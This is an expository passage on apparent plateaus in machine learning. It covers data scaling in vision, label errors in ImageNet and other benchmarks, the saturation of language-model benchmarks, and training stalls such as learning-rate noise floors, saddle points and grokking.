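Those features depended on data from elsewhere because VOC had too few labelled objects to train a large network. Girshick and colleagues first trained theirs to classify 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, using object names as labels, without boxes. With only the classifiers on top of it trained on VOC photographs, the network scored up to 46.2% on the 2007 edition of VOC, against 33.7% for the deformable part model. Fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the network itself, in this case on VOC, raised the score to 54.2%.

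In another experiment, on a detection benchmark with 200 classes, the benefit of extra data depended on which part of the system was trained on it. Doubling the cap on additional examples per class, from 500 to 1,000, left the score at 24.1% when only the classifiers were trained on them. But the score rose from 26.5% to 29.7% when Girshick and colleagues also used the additional examples to fine-tune the network.

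### From one million images to 300 million

R-CNN changed the model and the data together, so its results could not show how much a convolutional network would gain from more data alone. In an early test of this, Joulin, van der Maaten and colleagues (*Learning Visual Features from Large Weakly Supervised Data*, 2015) trained AlexNet, the network design used in R-CNN, to predict the words that people attached to their Flickr photographs. Its accuracy kept rising as the training set grew well beyond one million images, but levelled off after about 50 million.

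In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) suspected that AlexNet was too small, although they also thought that the Flickr photographs were less varied and their labels noisier. They used JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million images that an algorithm had labelled from web signals. About 20% of the labels were wrong. They pretrained ResNets, a deeper family of convolutional networks, on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million of these images and then fine-tuned them for detection. The scores rose with the logarithm of the number of images, with no plateau.

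On COCO, a harder detection benchmark with a stricter score, a ResNet pretrained on ImageNet reached 34.3%, and one pretrained on ImageNet and then JFT reached 37.4%. On VOC 2007, pretraining on JFT instead of ImageNet raised the score from 76.3% to 81.4%. The gain on COCO was larger for bigger networks, at about 1.9 points for a ResNet with 50 layers and 3 points for one with 152, which fits the suspicion about AlexNet.

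More pretraining images did not always give better results. On one set of COCO images, pretraining on 30 million JFT images gave 31.9%, less than the 34.5% from 1.2 million ImageNet images with a long training run. Each JFT subset got the same number of passes through its data, so the larger subsets got more training steps, and some of the apparent effect of data may be an effect of training time. But the run on the full collection took two months on 50 processors and stopped short of the planned schedule, so Sun and colleagues believed they had underestimated the gain.

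*On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that a study using Instagram photographs for pretraining also found logarithmic gains, and that model size appeared to be the bottleneck in all the work the paper surveyed.

Both Zhu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues found that performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the data. They drew opposite lessons, and much of the difference comes from how much work it takes to get ten times more data. Zhu and colleagues needed people to draw a box around every object, so labelling a trillion motorbikes would be absurd. Sun and colleagues used labels produced by an algorithm, and the resulting network was useful for detection, segmentation and estimating human poses.

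### Convolutional networks flatten before transformers

By 2017 the models seemed to have stalled. Sun and colleagues thought that better models were bringing little improvement because ImageNet was too small to make use of them. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, tested a very different model, the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that an object is the same object wherever it appears, but a Vision Transformer has to learn most of this from examples.

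Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained Vision Transformers and ResNets on 9, 30, 90 and about 300 million JFT images, then fitted a simple classifier on top with a few examples per ImageNet class. With 9 million images, a small Vision Transformer did much worse than a ResNet that used similar compute. From 90 million upwards it did better, because the ResNet's curve had flattened sooner. The same reversal happened with a larger pair of models.

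Someone who had tested only ResNets could have accurately reported that the gains from more data were running out, and someone who had tested both types on 9 million images would have discarded the transformer. In a separate comparison with the full dataset, Vision Transformers needed between a quarter and a half of the compute to match ResNets, and they showed no sign of saturating in the range that Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried. The experiment doesn't establish that the transformers would never flatten beyond that range, or that no ResNet recipe could have kept up.

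### Better pretraining, no better result

*Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) describes an important exception to the case for data. It draws on more than 4,800 experiments with Vision Transformers, ResNets and a third type of network, with between ten million and ten billion parameters. Each network had learned to classify images from JFT or from a 14-million-image version of ImageNet (the upstream task). The paper compares each network's accuracy on that task with its accuracy on more than 20 other image-recognition tasks (the downstream tasks), usually after training a simple classifier on a few examples per class.

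As upstream accuracy rose, downstream accuracy usually saturated, often far below 100%. The fitted curve was

downstream error = *k* × (upstream error)^α + *e*

where *e* is the error that would remain if the network were perfect upstream. Suppose that *k* is 0.5, α is 1 and *e* is 10%. Halving the upstream error from 40% to 20% then cuts the downstream error from 30% to 20%, but even a perfect upstream score leaves it at 10%. More data, a larger model and longer training all moved networks along the same curve, so none of the three offered a way around the floor.

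The value of *e* is an extrapolation, since no network had perfect upstream accuracy. Most of the networks also came from earlier projects, whose developers had often tuned them for ImageNet. Still, several downstream tasks had fully saturated within the measured range, so the plateau does not depend on the extrapolation. It also challenges an earlier finding by Kornblith and colleagues that accuracy on other tasks has a straight-line relation to ImageNet accuracy. Abnar and colleagues suspect that the earlier study covered too narrow a range of accuracies to show the bend.

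Abnar and colleagues found that the floor, *e*, changed when they pretrained on a different dataset and generally fell when they gave the classifier more downstream examples. They therefore rejected the idea that the floor is a property of the downstream task, for instance because some of its images are truly ambiguous, and traced it to a mismatch between the upstream and downstream tasks. On microscope images of bowel tissue, features from the middle layers of the network worked better than those from the top, which had presumably specialised in the upstream categories. A hospital with such images may gain very little from pretraining on another hundred million everyday photographs.

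### Scaling in 2025 and 2026

Vision models have continued to grow. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a Vision Transformer with 7 billion parameters, about eleven times as many as the largest model in the 2020 study. The training was self-supervised, using images without labels. With a detector trained on top of the frozen network, it scored 66.1% on COCO, where Sun and colleagues had reached 37.4% eight years earlier. Architecture and detection methods changed a great deal in between, so the gain cannot all be due to data.

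Siméoni and colleagues also refer to an ImageNet "accuracy plateau of recent years", which self-supervised models have now reached as well. Wrong labels in the ImageNet test set may explain part of this plateau. On tasks that need a description of every patch of an image, such as detecting and outlining objects, DINOv3 improved markedly on earlier models.

Another obstacle was that in long runs with models above about 300 million parameters, the descriptions of individual patches got worse as training went on, which made further scaling less useful. The training objective rewarded understanding the whole image, which could conflict with local detail. Siméoni and colleagues added a penalty, Gram anchoring, that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier copy of the network with better patch descriptions. *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators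 in Neighborhood Research* (2026) notes that this repairs the patch descriptions even after about a million training steps. The decline had come from the training procedure, not from a limit on model size or the supply of images.

Zhu and colleagues were right that mixtures of whole-object templates on HOG features were near their ceiling, since ten times the data hardly helped. But it was wrong to infer that object detection in general had little to gain from more data, and they encouraged this inference by not specifying in their 2012 summary which models they meant. R-CNN confirmed their forecast that the next big gains would come from better models, but it could not have learned its features without a million images from outside the benchmark.

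## ImageNet and other tests with errors in the answer key

The ImageNet accuracy plateau that Siméoni and colleagues mention may come as much from the test as from the models. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs organized by noun. From 2010 to 2017, researchers competed each year on a subset with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Each photograph has one official label. Top-1 scoring gives a program one guess to match that label, while top-5 scoring gives it five, which makes some allowance for photographs that show several objects.

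The contest used top-5 error. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winner's error as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012, 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers ended the classification contest.

### The human score

People usually compare these results with a human error of 5.1%, a figure from *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). They built a web page that showed a photograph beside all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each, and let an annotator pick up to five categories. One annotator practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 and missed 76, or 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, missed 102 of the same photographs. A second annotator practised on 100, labelled 258 and had an error of 12.0%.

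The human benchmark is therefore the score of one person, Andrej Karpathy, a co-author of the paper. With 1,500 photographs the standard error is about 0.6 points, so another sample could easily have given 4% or 6%. More than a third of his mistakes came from confusing similar things, such as breeds of dog, and in about a quarter he hadn't realised that the right category was on the list. Both kinds of mistake should become rarer with practice. The two annotators labelled 204 of the same photographs, and for all but five, at least one of them was right, an error of 2.4%.

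Russakovsky and colleagues did not treat the human error rate of 5.1% as a ceiling. They expected that people would soon need a lot of effort and expertise to beat the programs. In February 2015 *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported what its authors believed was the first result below that rate, but cautioned that this did not show that machines are generally better than people at recognising objects. Korzekwa's timeline for the research group AI Impacts dates beginner-level performance on ImageNet to 2012 and superhuman performance to 2015.

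Karpathy had actually predicted a ceiling earlier, for a smaller test. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 tiny test pictures in ten categories, and the best program scored about 80% when he wrote *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011). He labelled 400 of the pictures himself and got about 94% right. Many were ambiguous or badly cropped, and he doubted that programs would get beyond 85% to 90%. By 2015 they had reached 95%, and he added a note admitting he was wrong. His own score had already shown that more than 90% was possible, so his forecast was really about the methods of 2011.

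### Relabelling the photographs

Since the contest ended, researchers have mostly reported top-1 accuracy on its 50,000 validation photographs. AlexNet scored 56.4%, and the best single model of early 2020 scored 88.4%. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on a slightly smaller set of the photographs, and the best scored 91.3%. Progress had clearly slowed, and several groups re-examined the photographs to find out what the remaining errors were.

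The official labels are unreliable partly because of how ImageNet's makers collected them. They searched the web for a category name and asked people whether each photograph showed that thing. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, point out that a label can seem right until one sees the alternatives. One photograph labelled "quill" shows a feather boa, and one labelled "passenger car" shows a school bus. Another shows a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a lamp, but only "monitor" counts as correct. ImageNet also has separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

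Beyer and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's validation set. Six image models proposed labels for each photograph. If all six agreed with the official label, it stood. Five people judged the proposals for each of the other 24,889 photographs and could accept more than one. Against the new labels, the official labels scored only 90.0%, and two models scored about 90.5%.

They also found that gains on the old labels had become a poorer guide to gains on the new ones. Among the weaker half of their models, each extra point on the old labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new, compared with 0.51 among the stronger half. Some of the recent progress had come from learning the labellers' habits. For instance, most photographs of a "desktop computer" also show a monitor and a keyboard, so a program that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official label about 30% of the time.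 The best models matched it 71% of the time.

The training photographs have the same kind of faulty labels, which can cause a plateau during training. A 50-layer ResNet scored 76.0% after 90 passes through the data, 76.9% after 270 and 75.9% after 900. Beyer and colleagues then removed training photographs whose labels a strong model disputed, and used a loss that lets a photograph have several labels. The network now scored 76.6%, 78.2% and 78.5% after the same numbers of passes. The earlier plateau was therefore due to the labels and the loss rather than a limit of the network.

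*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) covers ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, people checked them, and the estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%. Removing or correcting the bad labels left the ranking of the models unchanged. A test set with wrong labels can therefore be good enough for choosing between two similar models and still be misleading about how much models can improve.

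Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed by hand every remaining mistake that a few top models made on a part of ImageNet that already had several accepted labels per photograph. The best models scored above 97% on it. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were not mistakes, but about 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer. The researchers collected 68 of the obvious ones into a small test on which a good model should be almost perfect, but the top models were far from it.

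### What a score of 91% means

If 6% of the labels in a test are wrong and a model never gives the wrong label on those items, all of its credit comes from the other 94%. A score of 91% then means that its accuracy on the correctly labeled items is 0.91/0.94, or 96.8%, so its error rate on them is about 3% rather than 9%.

The second assumption matters a good deal. In general,

score = (1 − *w*) × *a* + *w* × *m*

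where *w* is the share of wrong labels, *a* is the accuracy on sound items and *m* is how often the model reproduces a wrong label. If the model reproduces a third of the wrong labels, *a* is (0.91 − 0.02)/0.94, or 94.7%, and the error on sound items is over 5%.

Volkov and colleagues' data allow a check of this on a real model. Their seven trained annotators relabeled the whole validation set with suggestions from several AI models, marking every object that stands out at first sight. They found about 12% of the official labels wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from the 1,000 categories. Volkov and colleagues left these photographs out when they scored the models. EVA-02 is the best image classifier they tested, and GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images. The first two rows below combine their results for photographs with one label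 and with several.

| Photographs | Number | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old label correct, scored on the new key | 43,964 | 96.8% | 80.8% |
| Old label wrong, scored on the new key | 4,150 | 33.6% | 44.1% |
| All, scored on the new key | 48,114 | 91.4% | 77.6% |
| All, scored on the old key | 48,114 | 91.3% | 72.5% |

Here 8.6% of the old labels are wrong. A program that always named an object really in the picture could not score above 91.4% on the old key, and EVA-02 has practically reached that level. To do so without reproducing any wrong labels, it would have to be almost perfect on the correctly labeled photographs, but it gets 96.8% of them right (the same figure as in the invented example, by coincidence). The rest of its score on the old key must come from wrong labels, and subtraction shows that it reproduced at least a third of them, probably because the training labels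 contain the same mistakes.

This also explains why the new key hardly changed EVA-02's score. The model gained credit for about 1,400 photographs whose old labels were wrong and lost it for about as many where it had repeated the old key's mistake. GPT-5.4, which depends less on ImageNet's labels, gained five points. The remaining error of about 3% therefore applies only to photographs with sound labels. On the others, EVA-02 is usually wrong by the new key as well, probably because photographs that confused the original labellers are often hard.

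The new key has errors too. In an earlier trial on difficult photographs, the annotators rechecked the ones on which OpenAI's GPT-4o had disagreed with them, and accepted its answer about half the time. Volkov and colleagues are still checking their labels. But a program that names only what is in the photographs can score at most about 91% on the old key, and a score far above that would mostly mean that the program had learned the key's mistakes.

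### Saturated tests for language models

Tests for language models saturate faster. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They called a benchmark saturated if its scores can no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score anyone seems able to reach. If the scores can't separate the best models but those models are still well short of that level, they call it stagnation. This includes tests on which every model scores near zero.

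They measured saturation with the index exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the standard error of that gap. The index ranges from 0 to 1 and is near 1 when the gap is much smaller than its standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7 and counted as saturated.

The figure of nearly half depends on an unusual choice. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions in the standard error with its square root, so a test with 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32. If the best model scores 90% on such a test and the fifth best scores 88%, the index is 0.94, which is "very high" saturation. With the actual number of questions, it is 0.13, which is "low". When they tried the actual numbers, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, but the order of the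 benchmarks changed little, so the order is much more trustworthy than the figure of nearly half.

The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish a test that models have mastered from one on which they are all stuck at 40%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and note that new kinds of models can make a stagnant test useful again.

They recorded 14 properties of the benchmarks, such as age, number of questions and who wrote them, to see which were associated with saturation. Tests with more questions took longer to saturate, which is partly a result of how the index is defined. Expert-written tests were less saturated than others of similar age. Older tests were more saturated (54.5% for those over five years old, 42.9% for those under two), but this difference was not statistically significant. Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice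 made no visible difference, and neither did keeping the questions private, though only four benchmarks were private.

Forty of the 60 tests had documented faults, such as wrong answers or questions that had leaked into training data. These tests were more saturated but also older, so the study cannot show whether the faults caused the saturation. Akhtar and colleagues describe one case in which the test was at fault. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software, and it uses automatic checks to judge the repairs. OpenAI reported that in many of the tasks that models often fail, the checks reject working repairs. Models may also have seen the software in training, which would raise their scores.

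### When the experts' answers are wrong

Errors in an answer key lower the strongest system's score most, because a weak system would have missed those questions anyway. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Experts supplied the problems and the answers. The model seemed at first to have got several wrong, but when Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In each of these cases the corrected answer agreed with the model's, and its final score was 49 out of 50. If there were four such cases, the uncorrected key would have given it 90%, and a reader might have taken that score for the limit of what it could do.

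Checking the answer key only where a favoured model disagrees with it can inflate that model's score, because nobody looks for mistakes that the model and the key share. This is a serious worry for ImageNet, which has 1,000 fixed categories and is used to test models trained on the same labels. It is a smaller worry here because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so a model and an expert who made unrelated mistakes would rarely give the same wrong number.

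The remaining failure is also partly due to the question. It asks for an equation that produces a given curve, but the solution relies on a loose reading of the prompt. None of the five systems solved it. Chandra and colleagues kept it because researchers meet such imprecise problems. They ran each system only once, so a difference of a question or two between systems may be due to chance.

### High scores and consistency

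A score near the top can also make a system look better than it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try.

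Kelly and colleagues then asked how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 answers without a mistake. A model that is right on five of its six tries at a question scores 83% by the usual measure, but the chance that four tries picked from the six are all correct is one in three. The five best models averaged 86% on this stricter measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

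Part of the drop is arithmetic. A model that was right 97% of the time and made its mistakes at random would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The real models do better because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

Errors in the answer key account for little of the failure here, since another model that reviewed the wrong answers judged only 3% of them possibly correct. About 73% were visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the ability, because the best ones almost always solve something in every group. But one correct answer out of 16 meets that standard, and a model that always fails the same variant may well lack an ability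 that the variant needs.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the 86% figure is not a failure rate for everyday use. There is no human figure to compare it with, because nobody tested whether people would get all 16 right. On a single try, individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models.

Scores can look flat on a single try while still rising on the 16-answer measure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.8% on a single try and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8%, a gain smaller than the margin of error. On the 16-answer measure they scored 83.4% and 92.4%. The margins of error on those two figures overlap slightly, but the pattern is clearer when one model uses more computation for reasoning. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, it gained 4.7 points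 on a single try and 17.4 points on 16 in a row.

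## Training runs that stall and then improve

A training run can also stall when the test is sound and the model could still improve. The curves in this section mostly plot loss or accuracy against training steps, where one step is one update of the model's weights. Some stalls end when the developer changes a setting, and others end if the developer just continues training. The curve can look much the same in both cases.

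### A learning rate that is too high

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent or a variant of it. At each step, the program estimates the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) from a small random batch of training examples, then moves the weights the opposite way by an amount proportional to the learning rate. The estimate is noisy because each batch is only a sample, and this noise alone can produce a plateau. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show this in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* with a single weight, *x*, and the loss ½*dx*², a valley with its lowest point at *x* = 0 and steepness *d*.

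The true gradient is *dx*, but the program works with *dx* + ξ, where ξ is random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². With a learning rate of η, each step turns *x* into

(1 − η*d*)*x* − ηξ

The first part brings the weight closer to the bottom, and the second knocks it away again. Let *V* be the average of *x*² over many runs. A step turns *V* into (1 − η*d*)²*V* + η²σ², and *V* stops changing when the two effects balance, at ησ²/(*d*(2 − η*d*)). The average loss is ½*dV*, so it settles at

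ησ² / (2(2 − η*d*))

which is close to ησ²/4 when η*d* is small. Longer training cannot lower this floor, but a tenfold cut in the learning rate lowers it about tenfold.

Starting with a low rate doesn't solve this, because the weight takes too long to reach the bottom. Suppose *d* = 1, σ = 1 and the weight starts at *x* = 10, where the loss is 50. With a learning rate of 0.1, the average loss is close to its floor of 0.026 after 50 steps and is still there after 300. With a rate of 0.01, the floor is 0.0025, but the average loss is still 0.12 after 300 steps. A run that uses 0.1 for 50 steps and 0.01 for the next 250 reaches 0.0027. The plateau at 0.026 is a real ceiling for a run that keeps the rate at 0.1, but lowering the rate lets the loss fall further.

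In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), the paper that introduced ResNets, He, Zhang and colleagues routinely cut the learning rate during training. On ImageNet they started with a rate of 0.1 and divided it by ten whenever the error stopped falling, in runs of up to 600,000 steps. The error fell steeply just after each cut, then flattened before the next. On CIFAR-10 they fixed the cuts in advance, at steps 32,000 and 48,000 of 64,000. Someone who saw only the first half of such a run might well have thought the network had finished learning.

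The noise floor may not account for the whole drop after a learning-rate cut. In *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (2019), You, Wang and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate at different times. Without a cut, accuracy levelled off and oscillated below the level the other runs reached. When they computed the exact gradient from all the training images, cuts made almost no difference, as expected if noise causes the floor. But they argue that if the weights were only bouncing around a good solution, the best results before a cut should match those after it, and they don't. They propose instead that a high rate stops the network from fitting noisy details and that a lower one lets it learn more complex patterns.

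The argument against bouncing is weaker than it looks. A single weight that bounces around will sometimes land near the bottom, but a network with millions of weights would have to do so in nearly every direction at once, so even its lowest loss should stay close to the plateau. Both accounts may be partly right.

The size of the gain also depends on the kind of noise. The derivation above assumes the noise is equally strong everywhere. If it weakens as the gradient shrinks, the floor is lower, and in the extreme case plain gradient descent has no floor. *Same Loss, Same Noise, Opposite Schedules* (2026) reports a measurement on a real task that falls between constant noise and that extreme. With noise of that kind, a tenfold cut in the learning rate would lower the floor for plain gradient descent about 200-fold.

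Modern recipes can still run into this problem. Developers of large image generators often keep the learning rate constant and judge the model by a running average of its weights, which smooths out the bouncing but does not change the run. Hu and colleagues tried cutting the learning rate late in the training of a generator with 675 million parameters. The cut improved the images at four of five starting points and made them slightly worse at the fifth. They also tried Schedule-Free, a method that keeps taking large steps and averages the weights over an ever longer stretch of the run. It went on improving while the standard run began to level off. After 800,000 steps it scored 1.87, against 2.08 for the standard run, on a measure of image quality where lower is better.

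### A limit on depth that came from optimization

He and colleagues also found a plateau on a different axis, the number of layers. As they added layers to an ordinary ("plain") convolutional network, accuracy levelled off and then fell. On ImageNet, a plain network with 34 layers had a top-1 error of 28.54%, against 27.94% for one with 18.

The deeper network had a higher error even on its own training images, so overfitting was not the cause. It had enough capacity to match the 18-layer network. If 16 layers that pass their input on unchanged were added to the trained 18-layer network, the resulting 34-layer network would have exactly the same error. The training procedure failed to find a solution that good, and three times as many training steps did not help. He and colleagues suspected that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly, in which case the stall might eventually end, but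 too late to be useful.

The remedy in "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" was a shortcut that adds the input of each small group of layers to the group's output. The group then has to learn only the difference between its input and the desired output. To pass its input on unchanged, it can output zero, which is easier than learning to copy the input.

| Top-1 error on ImageNet | 18 layers | 34 layers |
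|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| Same network with shortcuts | 27.88% | 25.03% |

The shortcuts in this comparison add no weights, so the deeper network improved because it was easier to train. With 152 layers, the error fell to 21.43%. Kaiming He and colleagues fixed an optimization problem by changing the architecture, so a plateau can sometimes be removed by changing a part of the recipe that did not cause it.

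He and colleagues trained much deeper networks on CIFAR-10, where extra depth eventually stopped helping again, this time probably because there was too little data. A plain network with 110 layers had an error above 60%, while the best of five runs with shortcuts had 6.43%. A network with 1,202 layers fitted the training images almost perfectly but had a test error of 7.93%. They attributed this to overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million weights and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

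### Slow starts near a saddle point

A loss surface can be level at points other than its lowest. A saddle point, like the top of a mountain pass, is level, but the surface falls away from it in some directions. A training run that starts near a saddle point moves very slowly at first, even without noise.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked this out for a linear network with one hidden layer, which multiplies its input by one table of weights and the result by a second. The training data contain several features, meaning patterns in the input that go with patterns in the output, and each has a strength *s*. For one feature, let *a* be the weight in the first layer and *b* the weight in the second. The network has learned the feature when the product *u* = *ab* equals *s*. Gradient descent on the error ½(*s* − *ab*)² changes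 *a* at a rate proportional to *b*(*s* − *ab*), and *b* at a rate proportional to *a*(*s* − *ab*). Each weight needs the other to be large before it can move, so when both are tiny neither gets anywhere. If they start equal, then

τ d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. The solution is an S-curve, and the feature is half learned at time (τ/2*s*) × ln((*s* − *u*₀)/*u*₀), where *u*₀ is the starting value. From *u*₀ = 0.001, a feature with *s* = 1 takes 3.45τ and one with *s* = 0.1 takes 23τ. The table follows a network that has to learn both.

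| Time | Strong feature learned | Weak feature learned | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 1.01 |
| 3.45τ | 50% | 2% | 0.26 |
| 6τ | 99% | 3% | 0.0094 |
| 12τ | 100% | 10% | 0.0081 |
| 23τ | 100% | 50% | 0.0025 |
| 34τ | 100% | 90% | 0.0001 |

The error hardly changes between 6τ and 12τ, although the weak feature triples. The whole second improvement would be invisible on a linear axis from zero to one, because it is less than 1% of the plot's height.

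Saxe and colleagues note that in these linear networks every flat point other than the best solution is a saddle, so a run that starts from small random weights will escape if it continues for long enough. They also simulated a nonlinear network on the same data and got similar curves, but warned that the match probably depends on the problem.

In this model, lowering the learning rate, the usual remedy for a noise floor, prolongs the plateau. A tenfold cut makes τ ten times larger, so the plateau lasts ten times as many steps. Someone who cut the rate and saw no improvement might take that as confirmation that the network had reached its limit.

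### Grokking

Grokking is a delay between fitting the training examples and getting new ones right. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered it in *Grokking* (2022), using small transformers trained to fill in blanks in arithmetic tables. Their best-known example was division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. The network trained on half the table and was tested on the other half.

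Power and colleagues trained a network on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. Its training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Its test accuracy hardly rose above chance until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. The test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, which many developers would treat as a reason to stop. Power and colleagues stopped most of their other experiments after 100,000 steps. If they had stopped this one then, the network would have seemed only to have memorised the training answers.

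The delay is sensitive to the amount of training data. When the network trained on 25% to 30% of a table, removing one percentage point of the table from the training data raised the median time to good test accuracy by 40% to 50%. With much larger shares, training and test accuracy rose closer together. For some operations, such as *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the network never reached good test accuracy within the allotted steps, even when it trained on 95% of the table. Those flat curves don't show whether the runs were too short or the recipe could not have worked at any length.

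Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied what happens inside a network during the plateau. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The trained network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, so a full turn of the circle handles the wrap-around. It does this at five frequencies. Removing those five from its output reduced its performance to chance, while removing everything else slightly improved it.

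This gave them two measurements to apply to saved copies from earlier in the run. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept, so it shows how well the angle method works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it shows how well the network performs from memory.

| Epochs (passes through the training data) | Training and test loss | Hidden measurements |
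|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Excluded loss falls as the network memorises |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Both flat | Restricted loss starts to fall, excluded loss rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | The weights shrink sharply as the memorised solution disappears |

The network spent 8,000 epochs building the method it would later use, but neither the training curve nor the test curve showed this. Nanda and colleagues attribute the last phase to weight decay, which constantly pulls all weights towards zero. Weight decay favours the angle method because that method needs smaller weights than memorising does.

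Nobody could have used these measurements at epoch 5,000 to forecast the improvement, because the five frequencies came from the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, reports that researchers typically analyse the completed mechanism first and then look for it in earlier saved copies of the network. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a change will come.

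The cause is also less settled than this one case suggests. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (a constraint that discourages memorising), yet Power and colleagues' million-step run had no weight decay. Power and colleagues trained on random batches and found that this kind of noise helps, so it may have had a similar effect. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model that can grok without weight decay, and warns that similar learning curves can have different causes.

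The delay depends on the training setup. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, found ways to produce it with images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks. They attribute it to the size of the weights. Many sizes allow a good fit to the training data, but test loss is low only in a middle range, and a network that starts with large weights may take a long time to get there. Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Grok for You*, removed the delay by partly training a smaller network and copying its embedding, the table that turns each input symbol into numbers, into the larger one before training began.

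### What changes inside a model during a plateau

Grokking requires a fixed set of examples that the network sees repeatedly, but transformers also stall when every batch is new and there is nothing to memorise. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and write out the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The network quickly learned the first answer, which is just a copy of the first number. For the rest, it tended to repeat one symbol, and its internal vectors for different positions became almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means they point the same way.

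Meanwhile, the network was learning which numbers to attend to. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of its attention (the weight a transformer gives to each earlier symbol) that fell on the right numbers. The share rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved. To check that attention was the bottleneck, they changed how much of it went to the right positions. The plateau became shorter when they increased it and longer when they reduced it. A network that started with the attention layer and embeddings of a trained model had no significant plateau, whereas starting with only the trained embeddings, or with the trained later layers, made little difference. These experiments are stronger evidence that attention was the bottleneck than the early rise in attention alone.

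In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Sahasrabudhe (2026) built a task in which each prompt has *K* possible answers and a short code at the end specifies the right one. A network that ignores the code can do no better than assign equal probability to each answer, which gives a loss of ln *K*, or 3.0 when *K* is 20. Small transformers reached that loss within a few hundred steps, stayed there for up to several thousand, and then dropped almost to zero. The height of the plateau therefore showed that they were not yet using the code. For a purely linear network, which cannot combine the prompt with the code, ln *K* was a ceiling, and its loss stayed there for all 30,000 steps of the run.

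Sahasrabudhe tested seven explanations of the plateau and reports that six are false and the seventh is undecided. One was that the network learns the prompts one at a time, but halfway through the plateau it had mastered none of the 200 prompts sampled. Another was that having more possible answers makes the plateau longer. With 10,000 training pairs, the plateau lasted about 1,600 steps whether *K*, the number of possible answers, was 5 or 36, and with 20,000 pairs it lasted about 3,950 steps.

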